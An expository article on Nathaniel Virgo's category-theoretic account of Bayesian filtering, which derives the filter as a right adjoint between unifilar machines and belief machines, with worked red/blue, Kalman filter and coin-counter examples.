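# Nathaniel Virgo's category-theoretic account of Bayesian filtering and unifilar machines

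## Bayesian filtering and the categorical language of probability

Bayesian filtering is the task of tracking a system's hidden state from a stream of noisy observations. The observer knows how the system behaves, including the probability of every chance event in it, but not its current state. So the observer keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, called a belief, and updates it with each new observation.

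Nathaniel Virgo works on the origins of life, artificial life and mathematics, according to the Earth-Life Science Institute in Tokyo. The notice for his Oxford talk, *Generalised exponential families in category-theoretic probability*, lists his affiliation as the University of Hertfordshire. In *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, Virgo (2023) traces the mathematical structure of filtering to an adjunction, a precise matching between two kinds of map. The adjunction also accounts for filters that store a few parameters instead of a whole distribution, such as the Kalman filter used in control engineering.

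### The filtering problem

An example is a system with two hidden states, 1 and 2, that emits a red or blue signal at every time step. State 1 emits red with probability 0.8 and state 2 emits red with probability 0.3. After each signal, the state switches with probability 0.1, regardless of the colour. The observer sees only the colours.

If the observer starts with belief 0.5 in each state, red has probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If red appears, Bayes' rule gives 0.4/0.55 = 0.727 as the probability that the system was in state 1 when it emitted the signal. The state may have switched since, so the belief in state 1 for the next step is 0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.682. Blue has probability 0.45. If blue appears, the probability that the system was in state 1 when it emitted the signal is 0.1/0.45 = 0.222, and the belief in state 1 for the next step is 0.9 × 0.222 + 0.1 × 0.778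 = 0.278.

One can also do this in one step, starting from the joint probabilities of the colour and the next state. For instance, red followed by state 1 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.375.

| | Next state 1 | Next state 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.55 |
| Blue | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.45 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the new beliefs, 0.375/0.55 = 0.682 and 0.125/0.45 = 0.278. The colour is informative because it is correlated with the next state. If the two were independent, the top left entry would be 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275.

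The same recipe works for any finite system. Write κ(o, h′ | h) for the probability that hidden state h emits output o and moves to h′; this κ is the hidden-state model. An observer with belief b who sees o moves to the belief

b′(h′) = Σₕ b(h) κ(o, h′ | h) / Σₕ,ₖ b(h) κ(o, k | h),

where the denominator is the probability that b gave to o. The new belief then serves as the prior for the next observation.

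This recursion makes filtering practical. Fritz, Klingler and colleagues (2024), who developed their treatment of filtering independently of Virgo, point out in *Hidden Markov Models and the Bayes Filter in Categorical Probability* that the direct method conditions on the entire sequence of observations at once, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Twenty red or blue signals can form about a million different sequences. The filter needs to keep only the latest belief, which in the red/blue system is a single number. Their filter uses the same recursion as the calculation above but gives the belief at a different point in the cycle. It predicts first and updates second, so after a first red it would give 0.727, the belief about the state that emitted the signal, instead of 0.682.

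### Categories, functors and adjunctions

A category consists of objects and maps between them. A map from X to Y and a map from Y to Z compose to give a map from X to Z. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity map, which leaves any map it is composed with unchanged. The standard example has sets as objects and functions as maps. A functor from one category to another sends objects to objects and maps to maps, and preserves composition and identities.

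An adjunction involves two functors, F from a category C to a category D and G from D back to C. For every object X of C and every object Y of D, it matches the maps F(X) → Y in D one-to-one with the maps X → G(Y) in C. The matching must be natural, meaning that composing with a further map before matching gives the same result as composing after. F is the left adjoint and G the right adjoint.

Such a result matters because F determines G. Any two right adjoints of the same functor are the same up to a relabelling of their objects. If filtering is a right adjoint, its form follows from the corresponding left adjoint and needs no separate justification.

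### Markov kernels and Markov categories

The maps that matter for probability are Markov kernels. A Markov kernel sends each input to a probability distribution over outputs; *From Moore-Penrose to Markov via Gauss* (2025) glosses it as a function with random outcomes. The colour rule of the example is a kernel from hidden states to colours, and the switching rule is a kernel from hidden states to hidden states. On finite sets, a kernel f from X to Y followed by a kernel g from Y to Z gives

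(g∘f)(z | x) = Σᵧ g(z | y) f(y | x).

A distribution is a kernel whose input set has a single element. The 0.55 probability of red therefore comes from composing two kernels, the 50:50 prior followed by the colour rule.

Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, turned the features that such kernels share into axioms, building on work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs. A Markov category is a category in which one can also run maps in parallel, copy values and delete them. Running maps in parallel requires an object X⊗Y for each pair of objects X and Y, which can be read as the space of pairs (x, y). Kernels run in parallel act independently, so their probabilities multiply. Copying sends x to (x, x) with certainty. Deleting discards a value, and deleting one half of a joint distribution leaves the marginal of the other half.

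Under the axioms, copying a value and deleting one of the copies does nothing, and the two copies are interchangeable. Running a map and deleting its output is the same as deleting its input, which for kernels means that probabilities sum to one. Fritz compares ordinary measure theory to machine code and these axioms to a high-level programming language. A proof from the axioms holds for finite, Gaussian and measure-theoretic probability, and also for maps that record only which outputs are possible, without assigning them probabilities.

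Proofs in this setting usually use string diagrams. A box stands for a map and a wire for an object. Joining the output wire of one box to the input wire of another composes them, and two boxes with no wire between them run in parallel. A fork in a wire is a copy, and a wire that stops is a deletion. Each step of a proof replaces part of a diagram with another that is equal to it under the axioms.

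Copying also lets us define what it means for a map to involve no randomness, without mentioning probabilities. A map is deterministic if running it once and copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and running the map separately on each copy. The colour rule fails this test. From state 1, copying one signal gives two reds with probability 0.8, while generating two signals separately gives two reds with probability 0.64. A map on finite sets passes only if each of its probabilities p satisfies p² = p, which means p is 0 or 1, so the deterministic maps there are exactly the ordinary functions. The deterministic maps of any Markov category C form a category, C_det.

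### Conditionals

The division of each row by its total also has an abstract form. Let f be a map from A to X⊗Y. A conditional of f is a map c from X⊗A to Y that rebuilds f in two stages: draw x from the marginal of f, keep a copy of it, and feed x together with the original input a into c to obtain y. For finite sets this reads

f(x, y | a) = f(x | a) · c(y | x, a).

*Partial Markov Categories* (2025) uses "Markov category" only for categories in which every such f has a conditional, whereas Fritz and Virgo treat having conditionals as an additional property.

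The equation determines c by division where f(x | a) is positive. Where f(x | a) is zero, both sides are zero, so c can be any distribution over Y. In the red/blue system, every colour has positive probability under every belief, so c is always determined. But if the system is changed so that state 1 always emits red, an observer who is certain of state 1 gives blue probability zero, and Bayes' rule yields 0/0. Virgo calls such an observation "subjectively impossible". It can still occur if the observer's certainty is misplaced, and conditioning then does not determine what the observer should believe next.

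Mathematicians express this by saying that conditionals are unique almost surely, that is, up to changes on a set of probability zero. This caveat matters much more with continuous observations, because a real-valued measurement typically has probability zero of equalling any particular number. Fritz, Klingler and colleagues conclude that the posterior for one particular measurement is then arbitrary. Only the whole family of posteriors, one for each possible measurement, has a definite meaning, again up to a set of probability zero.

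### Distribution objects

A filter's states are beliefs, so the category must contain a space of beliefs as an object. Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2020) defined such objects in *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability*. A distribution object for X is an object PX with a sampling map from PX to X, such that every map f from A to X can be written in exactly one way as a deterministic map from A to PX followed by sampling. A Markov category is representable if every object has a distribution object.

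For the two hidden states, PH is the interval from 0 to 1. A point b is the belief that gives state 1 probability b, and the sampling map sends b to state 1 with that probability. The definition lets us read any kernel as a function whose values are distributions. The category of finite sets and kernels is not representable because PH is infinite even though H has two elements. Between two finite sets there are generally infinitely many kernels but only finitely many functions.

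The correspondence between arbitrary maps A → X and deterministic maps A → PX is an adjunction between the inclusion functor from C_det to C and the functor P from C to C_det. The identity on PX corresponds to the sampling map, and the identity on X corresponds to the map δ that sends each x to the distribution concentrated on x. Virgo's theorem about filtering has the same form, with machines in place of plain objects.

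However, sampling loses information. Suppose one observer's belief in state 1 is always 0.5, while another's is 0.682 with probability 0.55 and 0.278 with probability 0.45. Sampling from either observer's belief gives state 1 half the time, since 0.55 × 0.682 + 0.45 × 0.278 ≈ 0.5. Two different random maps into PX can therefore agree after sampling. The definition of a distribution object avoids this problem by admitting only deterministic maps. That is too strict for filtering, because a filter's next belief depends on a random observation.

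### Strong representability

The solution is to require determinism only once the observation is known. A map from A to X⊗Y is deterministic given X if its conditional on X is deterministic, ignoring values of X that have probability zero. A Markov category is strongly representable if, for every map f from A to X⊗Y, there is exactly one map from A to X⊗PY that is deterministic given X and gives f when followed by sampling from PY.

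In the example, X is the colour, Y is the next state, and f is the joint table computed from the 50:50 prior. The rewritten map must output a colour together with a belief about the next state. The belief is deterministic given the colour, so there is one for red and one for blue. Let r be the probability of state 1 under the belief for red. Sampling from the beliefs must reproduce the table, so 0.55 × r = 0.375 and r = 0.682. The same argument for blue gives 0.278. The unique rewriting therefore outputs red and the belief 0.682 with probability 0.55, and blue and the belief 0.278 with probability 0.45. These are the same beliefs the filter computes, although the definition does not use Bayes' rule.

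The determinism requirement forces this result. A different map could, on red, output a distribution certain of state 1 with probability 0.682 and one certain of state 2 otherwise. Sampling from it reproduces the same table, but the definition rules it out because its output is still random once the colour is known. Uniqueness also gives a cancellation rule that Virgo's proofs rely on. If two maps from A to X⊗PY are both deterministic given X and agree after sampling, they are equal.

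Much of the literature assumes less than strong representability. *Categorical algebra of conditional probability* (2025), for example, uses a weaker condition, which requires that two kernels that agree almost surely also agree almost surely as distribution-valued functions. Fritz, Gonda and colleagues proved that, for categories with conditionals, strong representability is equivalent to this condition together with a second one. The second condition requires that any map into PX that is almost surely deterministic be almost surely equal to the deterministic map recovered from its samples.

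### Dist, BorelStoch and Stoch

One of the two settings Virgo works in is Dist, where the objects are sets of any size and a map assigns to each input a finitely supported distribution, one that gives positive probability to only finitely many outcomes. PX is the set of all such distributions on X. Virgo proves that Dist is strongly representable using the general form of the division just carried out, which shows that the belief attached to x must be f(x, y | a)/f(x | a) wherever the denominator is positive. He adds that this last step does not carry over to a variant in which probabilities are not real numbers, so strong representability is not automatic.

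BorelStoch covers continuous quantities. Its objects are the standard Borel spaces, which include finite and countable sets, the real line and Euclidean space, and integrals replace the sums in the composition rule. Fritz, Gonda and colleagues showed that it too is strongly representable. The key step is to modify a map f that is deterministic only almost surely so that it is deterministic everywhere. Determinism means that f(S ∩ T | x) = f(S | x) f(T | x) for all measurable sets S and T. In a standard Borel space it is enough to check countably many sets. Each check fails only on a set of probability zero, so the set of x where any check fails also has probability zero. The modified map sends every x in that set to one chosen point and agrees with f elsewhere.

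Stoch, which admits all measurable spaces, is too large. It lacks conditionals because, as Fritz records, some joint distributions on general measurable spaces have no conditional distribution. If Stoch were strongly representable, one could obtain a conditional for any joint distribution by taking the conditional of the rewritten map and sampling from it, so Stoch cannot be strongly representable. Stoch also counts some distributions as deterministic even though they are not concentrated on any point. An example is an uncountable set where only the countable subsets and their complements are measurable, with probability 0 for the countable subsets and 1 for their complements. This distribution passes the copying test because every probability in it is 0 or 1.

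The definition that all this depends on appears in the last section of the second version (2 November 2020) of the preprint by Fritz, Gonda, Perrone and Rischel. They made no further use of it there but thought it might become important in other foundational work. The third version and the 2023 journal article omit it, so Virgo cites the second version. He understands that they dropped it to improve the narrative, not because of any technical defect.

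## Unifilar machines and the adjunction that yields the filter

Virgo applies strong representability to machines. A machine has an internal state and, at each time step, takes in an input, emits an output and moves to a new state. The adjunction is between a category of systems an observer might want to track and a category of filters.

### Mealy, Moore and comb machines

A stochastic Mealy machine consists of a state space S and a Markov kernel α from I⊗S to O⊗S, where I is the space of inputs and O the space of outputs. The machine receives each input before producing an output, so the output can depend on the input. The kernel produces the output and the next state together, so they can be correlated.

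A Moore machine emits its output before the input arrives. In the deterministic case it has a readout function from S to O and an update function from I×S to S. Replacing both functions with kernels makes the machine stochastic, but the update then has no access to the output that the readout drew. The red/blue system can still be modelled this way, because the colour and the switch are independent given the hidden state. But the filter for that system has to move from belief 0.5 to 0.682 after red and to 0.278 after blue, and an update that depends only on the old belief cannot do that.

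Baltieri and Virgo (2026), in *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation*, apply the standard construction for making automata deterministic to a Moore machine of this kind. The states of the new machine are again distributions over the old states, but its updates average over the outputs instead of conditioning on one of them. In the red/blue system, the update takes belief p to 0.1 + 0.8p regardless of the colour, so an observer who starts at 0.5 stays there.

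One common remedy is to make the readout deterministic, so that the state determines the output and the update can take the output into account. This does not suit filtering, because a belief of 0.5 does not determine the next colour.

Virgo's alternative is the comb machine, which has a kernel α of the same type as a Mealy machine's and a readout map α• from S to O. Running α and deleting the next state must give the same result as deleting the input and running α•. The output therefore cannot depend on the input, but the next state can depend on the input and be correlated with the output. In a category with conditionals, α splits into two stages. First α• draws the output, then an update map u takes the output, the input and the old state to the next state.

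Suppose the red/blue system has a lever that someone may pull after each signal. If nobody pulls it, the state switches with probability 0.1 as before, and if somebody does, it switches with probability 0.5. This is a comb machine, because the colour appears before anyone pulls the lever. A lever that changed the colour of the current signal would require a Mealy machine. Without inputs, the two kinds of machine coincide.

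A map from one machine (S, α) to another (T, β) is a kernel f from S to T such that running α and then applying f to the new state gives the same joint distribution as applying f first and then running β. If such an f exists, β can reproduce all the observable behaviour of α, though it may have to start in a random state. Virgo lets these maps be random because nobody observes the states of the machines they connect.

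### The unifilar condition

A unifilar machine is a comb machine whose kernel α is deterministic given O. Its output is random, but the current state, input and output together determine the next state. The red/blue system is not unifilar, because after state 1 emits red, the next state may be 1 or 2.

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives a simple unifilar example, the Golden Mean Process, which produces every binary sequence with no two consecutive 0s. In state A it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in state B it always emits 1. It moves to B after emitting 0 and to A after emitting 1.

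The condition comes from computational mechanics, a field that measures the structure of a random process by the memory needed to predict it. Two pasts are equivalent if they give the same distribution over futures. The equivalence classes are the states of the process's ε-machine, the smallest unifilar machine that predicts the future as well as is possible from the entire past. Barnett and Crutchfield extended this to processes with inputs. Their ε-transducer groups joint pasts of inputs and outputs that give the same distribution over future outputs for every sequence of future inputs.

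They also proved that the ε-transducer is unifilar. The proof starts with two equivalent pasts and appends the same input a and the same output b to both. The probability that b occurs and a particular future follows is the probability of b times the probability of that future given b. This product and the probability of b are the same for both pasts. If the probability of b is positive, dividing by it shows that the extended pasts are also equivalent. If it is zero, b never occurs after either past. Bayes' rule uses the same division and makes the same exception for zero. Virgo took the unifilarity condition from this work but dropped the assumption that the process's statistics stay constant over time.

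An observer who knows the current state of a unifilar machine can follow it indefinitely from its inputs and outputs. Barnett and Crutchfield note that other models typically require the observer to keep a distribution over the states, which is the filtering problem.

Virgo requires maps between unifilar machines to be deterministic. He reasons that we can usually observe the state of such a machine, so a map should pair each state of one machine with a definite state of the other. The theorem also fails without this requirement, as an example below shows.

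### The belief machine

The functor B turns a hidden-state model κ into its belief machine B(κ), a construction known as unifilarisation. The states of B(κ) are the points of PH, the distributions over the hidden states. To build its kernel, one first samples a hidden state from the current belief and runs κ on that state and the input. This gives a kernel from I⊗PH to O⊗H, which produces an output and a new hidden state. By strong representability, there is exactly one kernel from I⊗PH to O⊗PH that is deterministic given O and reproduces the first kernel when a hidden state is sampled from the new belief, and this is the kernel of B(κ).

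With an input i, the update formula for finite systems becomes

b′(h′) = Σₕ b(h) κ(o, h′ | i, h) / Σₕ b(h) κ•(o | h).

The input appears only in the numerator because a comb machine's output cannot depend on it. In the version with the lever, pulling it does not change the prediction of the current colour but resets the belief to 0.5, whichever colour came up.

Without the lever, let p be the belief in state 1. The belief machine emits red with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. Its next state is

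- (0.03 + 0.69p) / (0.3 + 0.5p) after red,
- (0.07 + 0.11p) / (0.7 − 0.5p) after blue.

| Belief p | Probability of red | Next belief after red | Next belief after blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.476 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.682 | 0.278 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.811 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the top and bottom rows, the observer is certain of the state, so the colour carries no information and the belief changes only because the state may switch. A run of reds starting from 0.5 raises the belief at every step towards about 0.851 without ever reaching it, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs even with only two hidden states.

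Computational mechanics already had a version of this machine. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, use the same update formula and call the beliefs mixed states, an idea they trace to the statistician David Blackwell more than half a century earlier. Their machine starts from the long-run distribution of the hidden states and contains only the beliefs an observer can reach from there, whereas B(κ) contains every belief. They note that the set of reachable beliefs is typically infinite even when the hidden system is finite. The Golden Mean Process is an exception with only three reachable beliefs. An observer starts with probability 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, then knows the hidden state after one output, since 0 leads to B and 1 leads to A.

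Planners in control theory often use the same construction when the state is only partially observed. They treat the belief as a fully observed state and choose inputs based on it. According to Baltieri and Virgo, deleting the observations from the unifilar machine gives the model that such planners use. Without inputs, this model is a kernel from beliefs to beliefs. Fritz, Klingler and colleagues likewise proved that the successive outputs of their filter form a Markov chain.

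Chaining the updates gives the posterior for a whole sequence of observations. After red and then blue, the belief in state 1 goes from 0.5 to 0.682 and then to 0.404. The direct method gives the same answer, since the sequence has probability 0.1975, the sequence together with a final state of 1 has probability 0.07975, and 0.07975/0.1975 = 0.404. The results agree because the factor 1/0.55 from the first update cancels between the numerator and denominator of the second. The order of the colours matters, since blue followed by red gives 0.505.

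Virgo states the result for any number of steps and any sequence of inputs, but omits the inductive proof for lack of space. The proof relies on the update being deterministic given the output, because the filter recomputes every intermediate belief from the recorded observations, and a random update could give a different belief the second time.

### Subjectively impossible observations

Bayes' rule gives no posterior for a subjectively impossible observation. In the variant of the red/blue system where state 1 always emits red, the belief in state 1 after observing blue is 0.07(1 − p) / [0.7(1 − p)]. This equals 0.1 for every p below 1, but at p = 1 it is 0/0, which is undefined.

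The definition of B does not require the gap to be filled with 0.1, although this is a natural choice because it is the value for every other belief. The approach also does not work in general. If a third state could also emit blue, the posterior for beliefs close to certainty would depend on how the observer divided the small remaining probability between states 2 and 3, so different ways of approaching certainty would give different limits.

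The kernel B(κ) is still unique, because it gives the joint distribution of the output and the next belief, and an output of probability zero contributes nothing to that distribution. Only the update map u, obtained by splitting the kernel into two stages, is ambiguous. Virgo lets u take any value on subjectively impossible outputs. Baltieri and Virgo define the next state only for outputs of positive probability, which removes the ambiguity for distributions with finitely many possible outcomes. They doubt that their approach extends to BorelStoch.

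In the modified red/blue system, the problem can only arise at the first step, because every update allows for a possible switch and so keeps all later beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9. If the hidden state never changes, an observer who is certain of the wrong state can at any time receive an observation they considered impossible.

### The adjunction

Let F be the functor that sends each unifilar machine to itself, viewed as an ordinary comb machine. F keeps the state space and kernel and forgets only that the machine is unifilar and that its maps are deterministic. Virgo's Theorem 2.7 states that B is right adjoint to F in every strongly representable Markov category. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Models* (2023), an earlier conference version of the paper, describes this as an adjunction between "dynamical" and "epistemic" models of a hidden process.

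Let (S, α) be a unifilar machine and (H, κ) a hidden-state model. The random maps from S to H that respect the dynamics of α and κ correspond one-to-one to the deterministic maps from S to PH that respect the dynamics of α and B(κ).

For example, take a machine whose state is the full record of colours so far. It starts with an empty record, emits each colour with the probability that the red/blue model assigns it given the current record, and appends that colour to the record. It is unifilar because the old record and the new colour determine the new record. Let f send each record to a hidden state drawn from the posterior for that record.

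This f respects the dynamics, meaning that applying it before or after a step gives the same joint probabilities for the output and the next hidden state. For example, starting from the empty record, the machine emits red with probability 0.55 and f then draws state 1 with probability 0.682, so the pair has probability 0.375. If f instead draws a hidden state first, with equal probabilities, and the model then runs, the probability of red followed by state 1 is also 0.375. Under the theorem, f corresponds to the function that sends each record to its posterior. This function replaces a growing list with a single number.

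For the general proof, let f be any map from S to H that respects the dynamics, so that

α, then f = f, then κ.

Representability gives exactly one deterministic map f♯ from S to PH that yields f when followed by sampling. On the left, replace f by f♯ followed by sampling. On the right, the same replacement gives f♯, then sampling, then κ. By the definition of B, sampling and then running κ has the same result as running B(κ) and then sampling. Hence

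α, then f♯, then sample = f♯, then B(κ), then sample.

The next step is to cancel the sampling. Cancellation is valid if the maps that precede the sampling on each side are deterministic given O. On the left, α has this property because the machine is unifilar, and applying the deterministic map f♯ to its new state preserves it. On the right, B(κ) has the property by construction, and applying a deterministic map beforehand does not disturb it. Strong representability therefore gives

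α, then f♯ = f♯, then B(κ),

which means that f♯ is a map of unifilar machines from (S, α) to B(κ). Every step can be reversed, so each such map also comes from exactly one f. The matching is natural because sampling is natural. The same argument works for Mealy machines, without the comb condition.

Without determinism, sampling does not cancel. The single belief "fair coin" and an even mixture of the beliefs "surely heads" and "surely tails", for instance, both yield heads half the time. Cancelling a map at this end of an equation requires it to be a monomorphism, and the sampling map usually is not one. (Virgo's paper has "epimorphisms" here, which is a slip.)

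The coin also shows why maps between unifilar machines must be deterministic. Suppose a coin lies hidden under a cup, heads or tails up, and the system emits the same signal at every step. Now take a machine with a single state that always emits that signal. One map from the machine to the system sends its state to heads or tails with equal probability. If random maps into the belief machine were allowed, this map would correspond to at least two of them, one that sends the state to the belief "fair coin" and one that sends it to certainty of heads or certainty of tails with equal probability. Both respect the dynamics because nothing ever changes. Requiring determinism rules out the second and restores the one-to-one correspondence.

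The matching pairs the identity map on B(κ) with the sampling map from the belief machine to κ. A belief machine in state 0.5 therefore produces colour sequences with the same probabilities as the red/blue system started in either state with equal probability. The matching also pairs the identity map on a unifilar machine with δ, the map into its belief machine that sends each state to certainty about that state. In the Golden Mean Process, an observer who is certain of A and sees 0 becomes certain of B, so δ respects the dynamics. δ does not respect the dynamics of the red/blue system, where certainty of state 1 becomes a belief of 0.9 after one step.

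### What the adjunction adds

A Bayes filter exists under weaker assumptions than Virgo's. Fritz, Klingler and colleagues construct one in every Markov category with conditionals. This includes the category of finite sets and kernels, where Virgo's theorem does not apply because there is no object PH for the example's hidden states. Their construction also gives a filter, which they believe is new, for systems where one knows only which transitions are possible.

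The adjunction determines how other correct filters relate to the recursion. For every map from a unifilar machine to κ that respects the dynamics, there is exactly one map from that machine to B(κ) that gives back the original map when followed by sampling. This covers both the record-keeping machine and filters that store only a few parameters, such as the Kalman filter.

The theorem also characterises filtering without a formula, because F determines its right adjoint. The unifilar condition already refers to conditionals, and strong representability already guarantees a unique posterior for each possible output. The adjunction extends that guarantee from a single update to whole machines and the maps between them.

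Because B is a functor, it also applies to maps between hidden-state models. Suppose the red/blue system also contains a clock that affects neither the colours nor the switching. Forgetting the clock is a map from the larger model to the smaller one, and B turns it into a map between their belief machines that removes the clock from each belief. An observer therefore reaches the same belief about the two states whether they drop the clock before or after updating.

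## When a machine's states can be read as beliefs

A physical filter contains voltages, counts or numbers in memory rather than probability distributions, so someone has to specify which belief each of its states stands for. Virgo represents this assignment as a map ψ from a unifilar machine into the belief machine B(κ). The map sends each state s of the filter to a distribution over the hidden states of κ, and ψ(h | s) is the probability that distribution gives to the hidden state h. Virgo calls ψ an interpretation map, a term from his earlier work with Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor.

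### The filtering equation

A map into B(κ) must respect the dynamics. Updating the device and then looking up its new belief must give the same result as looking up the old belief and applying Bayes' rule to it. For finite sets and a system without inputs, this means

Σₕ ψ(h | s) κ(o, h′ | h) = p(o | s) · ψ(h′ | u(o, s)),

where p(o | s) = Σₕ ψ(h | s) κ•(o | h) is the probability that the current belief gives to observation o, and u(o, s) is the device's next state. The left side is the joint prediction of the observation and the next hidden state. The right side is the predicted probability of the observation times the belief held after the update. If the system has inputs, the device receives them along with the observations, and κ and u depend on them too. As before, a subjectively impossible observation leaves the next state open.

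The update map u is the physical part of the machine. A unifilar machine also emits outputs, which here are simulated observations drawn with probability p(o | s), determined by ψ and κ. A real device receives observations but need not generate any. One device can therefore correspond to several unifilar machines with the same updates but different outputs, depending on how an observer interprets its states.

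### The Kalman filter

Suppose the hidden state is a number h. At each step the observation is h plus noise, and the next hidden state is h plus separate noise. Both noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The device stores two numbers, m and v, which ψ maps to a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

Under this belief, the observation and the next hidden state both have mean m and variance v + 1. Their covariance is v, because both contain h. The standard formula for conditioning one normal variable on another then gives the update

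m′ = m + v/(v + 1) · (o − m),

v′ = (v + 1) − v²/(v + 1) = (2v + 1)/(v + 1).

With prior mean 1, prior variance 1 and observation 3, the new mean is 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 and the new variance is 1.5.

With several dimensions, let C and D be the matrices that take the hidden state to the expected observation and the expected next state. Let Σ be the joint covariance of the observation (O) and the next state (H) under the current belief. The update is

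m′ = Dm + Σ_HO Σ_OO⁻¹ (o − Cm),

V′ = Σ_HH − Σ_HO Σ_OO⁻¹ Σ_OH.

Virgo's sketch of the filter, which also allows the two noises to be correlated, omits the terms Dm and Cm. It gives the right answer when the prior mean is zero, but in the example above it would give 1.5 instead of 2.

The variance does not depend on the observations. Starting from 1, it goes to 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, and converges to 1.618. If the observer's initial belief already has this limiting variance, the device only needs to store the mean, which it updates by m′ = 0.382m + 0.618o. This is a weighted average of the old value and the new observation, as in many simple smoothing circuits. If both noise variances were 100, the limiting variance would be 161.8, but the weights would be the same. The smoother's dynamics are therefore equally consistent with an interpretation in which its beliefs are sharp and one in which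 they are vague.

### One counter, two readings

Filtering becomes learning about a fixed unknown quantity when the hidden state never changes and the observations are independent given that state. In this case, the filtering equation reduces to Bart Jacobs's categorical definition of a conjugate prior, a family of priors that also contains all the resulting posteriors, so a device can update the prior's parameters without recomputing a whole distribution. Virgo says that one of his main motivations was to find a more abstract view of this definition.

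For instance, a counter might start in state (1, 1) and, from any state (i, j), add one to i after heads or one to j after tails. An observer can read (i, j) as a Beta distribution over the coin's unknown probability x of heads, with density proportional to xⁱ⁻¹(1 − x)ʲ⁻¹. The predicted probability of heads is the mean of this distribution, i/(i + j). Under Bayes' rule, heads multiplies the density by x and tails multiplies it by 1 − x, up to normalization. This raises the corresponding exponent by one, which matches the counter's update.

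The same counter can track which of two coins is in use, one with probability 0.75 of heads and the other with 0.25. If both are equally likely at the start, each head multiplies the odds on the first coin by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After i heads and j tails, the odds are 3ᵏ, where k = i − j, and the belief in the first coin is 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ).

| Counter state | Beta reading: probability of heads | Two-coin reading: belief in first coin | Two-coin reading: probability of heads |
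|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| (3, 1) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| (10, 8) | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

At (3, 1), the probability of heads is 3/4 under the Beta reading and 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70 under the two-coin reading. The counter updates the same way under both. The two-coin reading uses only k, so it also fits a smaller device that stores only k.

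Both readings come from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, but two of the paper's formulas contain errors. The formula for the first model swaps the probabilities of the two outcomes. The formula for the two-coin beliefs swaps the coins and gives probabilities that add up to one half.

### The 2021 framework and what the adjunction changes

Virgo and colleagues asked when a physical system's internal states amount to beliefs about the outside world. Their approach resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer explains a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. They define an interpretation as a hidden-state model κ and a map ψ that together satisfy a consistency equation. Given κ and ψ, whether the equation holds depends only on the system's update rule, which an observer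 can in principle measure.

Their devices may update at random. For finite sets, the consistency equation is the filtering equation above, except that it must hold for every state s′ that the device might move to:

Σₕ ψ(h | s) κ(o, h′ | h) = p(o | s) · ψ(h′ | s′).

Requiring this only on average would be too weak. In the example of the coin under the cup, a device could then jump at random from the state for "fair coin" to the state for "surely heads" or "surely tails", even though the signal carries no information. The 2021 equation rules out such jumps.

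A machine's states can be read as beliefs even if it moves randomly after a subjectively impossible observation, meaning one that its current belief rules out. One of the paper's examples is a three-state device that learns which of two hidden states holds from a single observation. Its initial state stands for even odds, and the other two each stand for certainty of one hidden state. If the device is in one of the certain states and receives the observation that this state rules out, it may jump to any state with any probabilities.

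In the adjunction, the observation determines the device's next state except in these impossible cases, so the simpler filtering equation is enough. For finite devices, this restriction loses very little generality. Under the 2021 equation, if a device can reach two different states after the same possible observation, those states must stand for the same belief, so merging all states that stand for the same belief removes the randomness.

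The adjunction has the advantage of making an interpretation a structure-preserving map, and such maps compose. The 2021 paper used the counter to show how one device can inherit an interpretation from another, but left the general theory for later. In the adjunction, a device inherits an interpretation by composition. The map from (i, j) to k, followed by the map from k to beliefs about the two coins, gives a map from the counter into the belief machine. This map preserves outputs only if the counter has the outputs of the two-coin reading, since the Beta reading predicts different probabilities.

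### How much the equation rules out

The equation does not constrain the actual environment. Suppose the source alternates between heads and tails. After 100 flips the counter is at (51, 51), which the Beta reading interprets as a confident belief that the coin is close to fair. The next flip is fully predictable, but the counter still predicts heads with probability 0.5. Its beliefs are consistent with a model of independent flips, which is wrong for this source. Virgo and colleagues allow this deliberately, since a system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another.

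Interpretations are also easy to find. Every device has a trivial one, in which the model has only one hidden state and there is nothing to learn. Every deterministic device with more than one state also has a non-trivial one, in which the model's hidden state is a copy of the device's own state, the observations are random, and each device state is read as certainty about the copy. The filtering equation holds because the device and the copy update by the same rule. This interpretation is the map δ from the adjunction. We therefore learn little about a deterministic device from the fact that it has some non-trivial interpretation, but the claim that its states stand for beliefs about a particular system κ can fail.

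For random devices, the equation can be very restrictive. Virgo and colleagues show that a finite device in which every transition has positive probability has only trivial interpretations, in which all states stand for the same belief. This is because the device could move from any state to any other after any observation that has positive probability under the first state's belief, and the equation assigns the same posterior to every state it could move to.

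The criterion is sensitive to tiny errors. Suppose a two-state memory stores the last signal it received, and the signal reveals the new hidden state exactly. Each of the memory's states can then stand for certainty about one of the two hidden states. If the memory stores the wrong signal one time in a billion, every transition becomes possible and only the trivial interpretations remain, although the memory works almost as well as before.

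The exactness requirement also excludes ordinary computers. Even the red/blue system leads an observer through infinitely many beliefs, so a device with finitely many states, such as a computer, cannot track it exactly. A computer running the filter rounds its numbers, so its states do not count as beliefs about the system, however small the rounding errors are.

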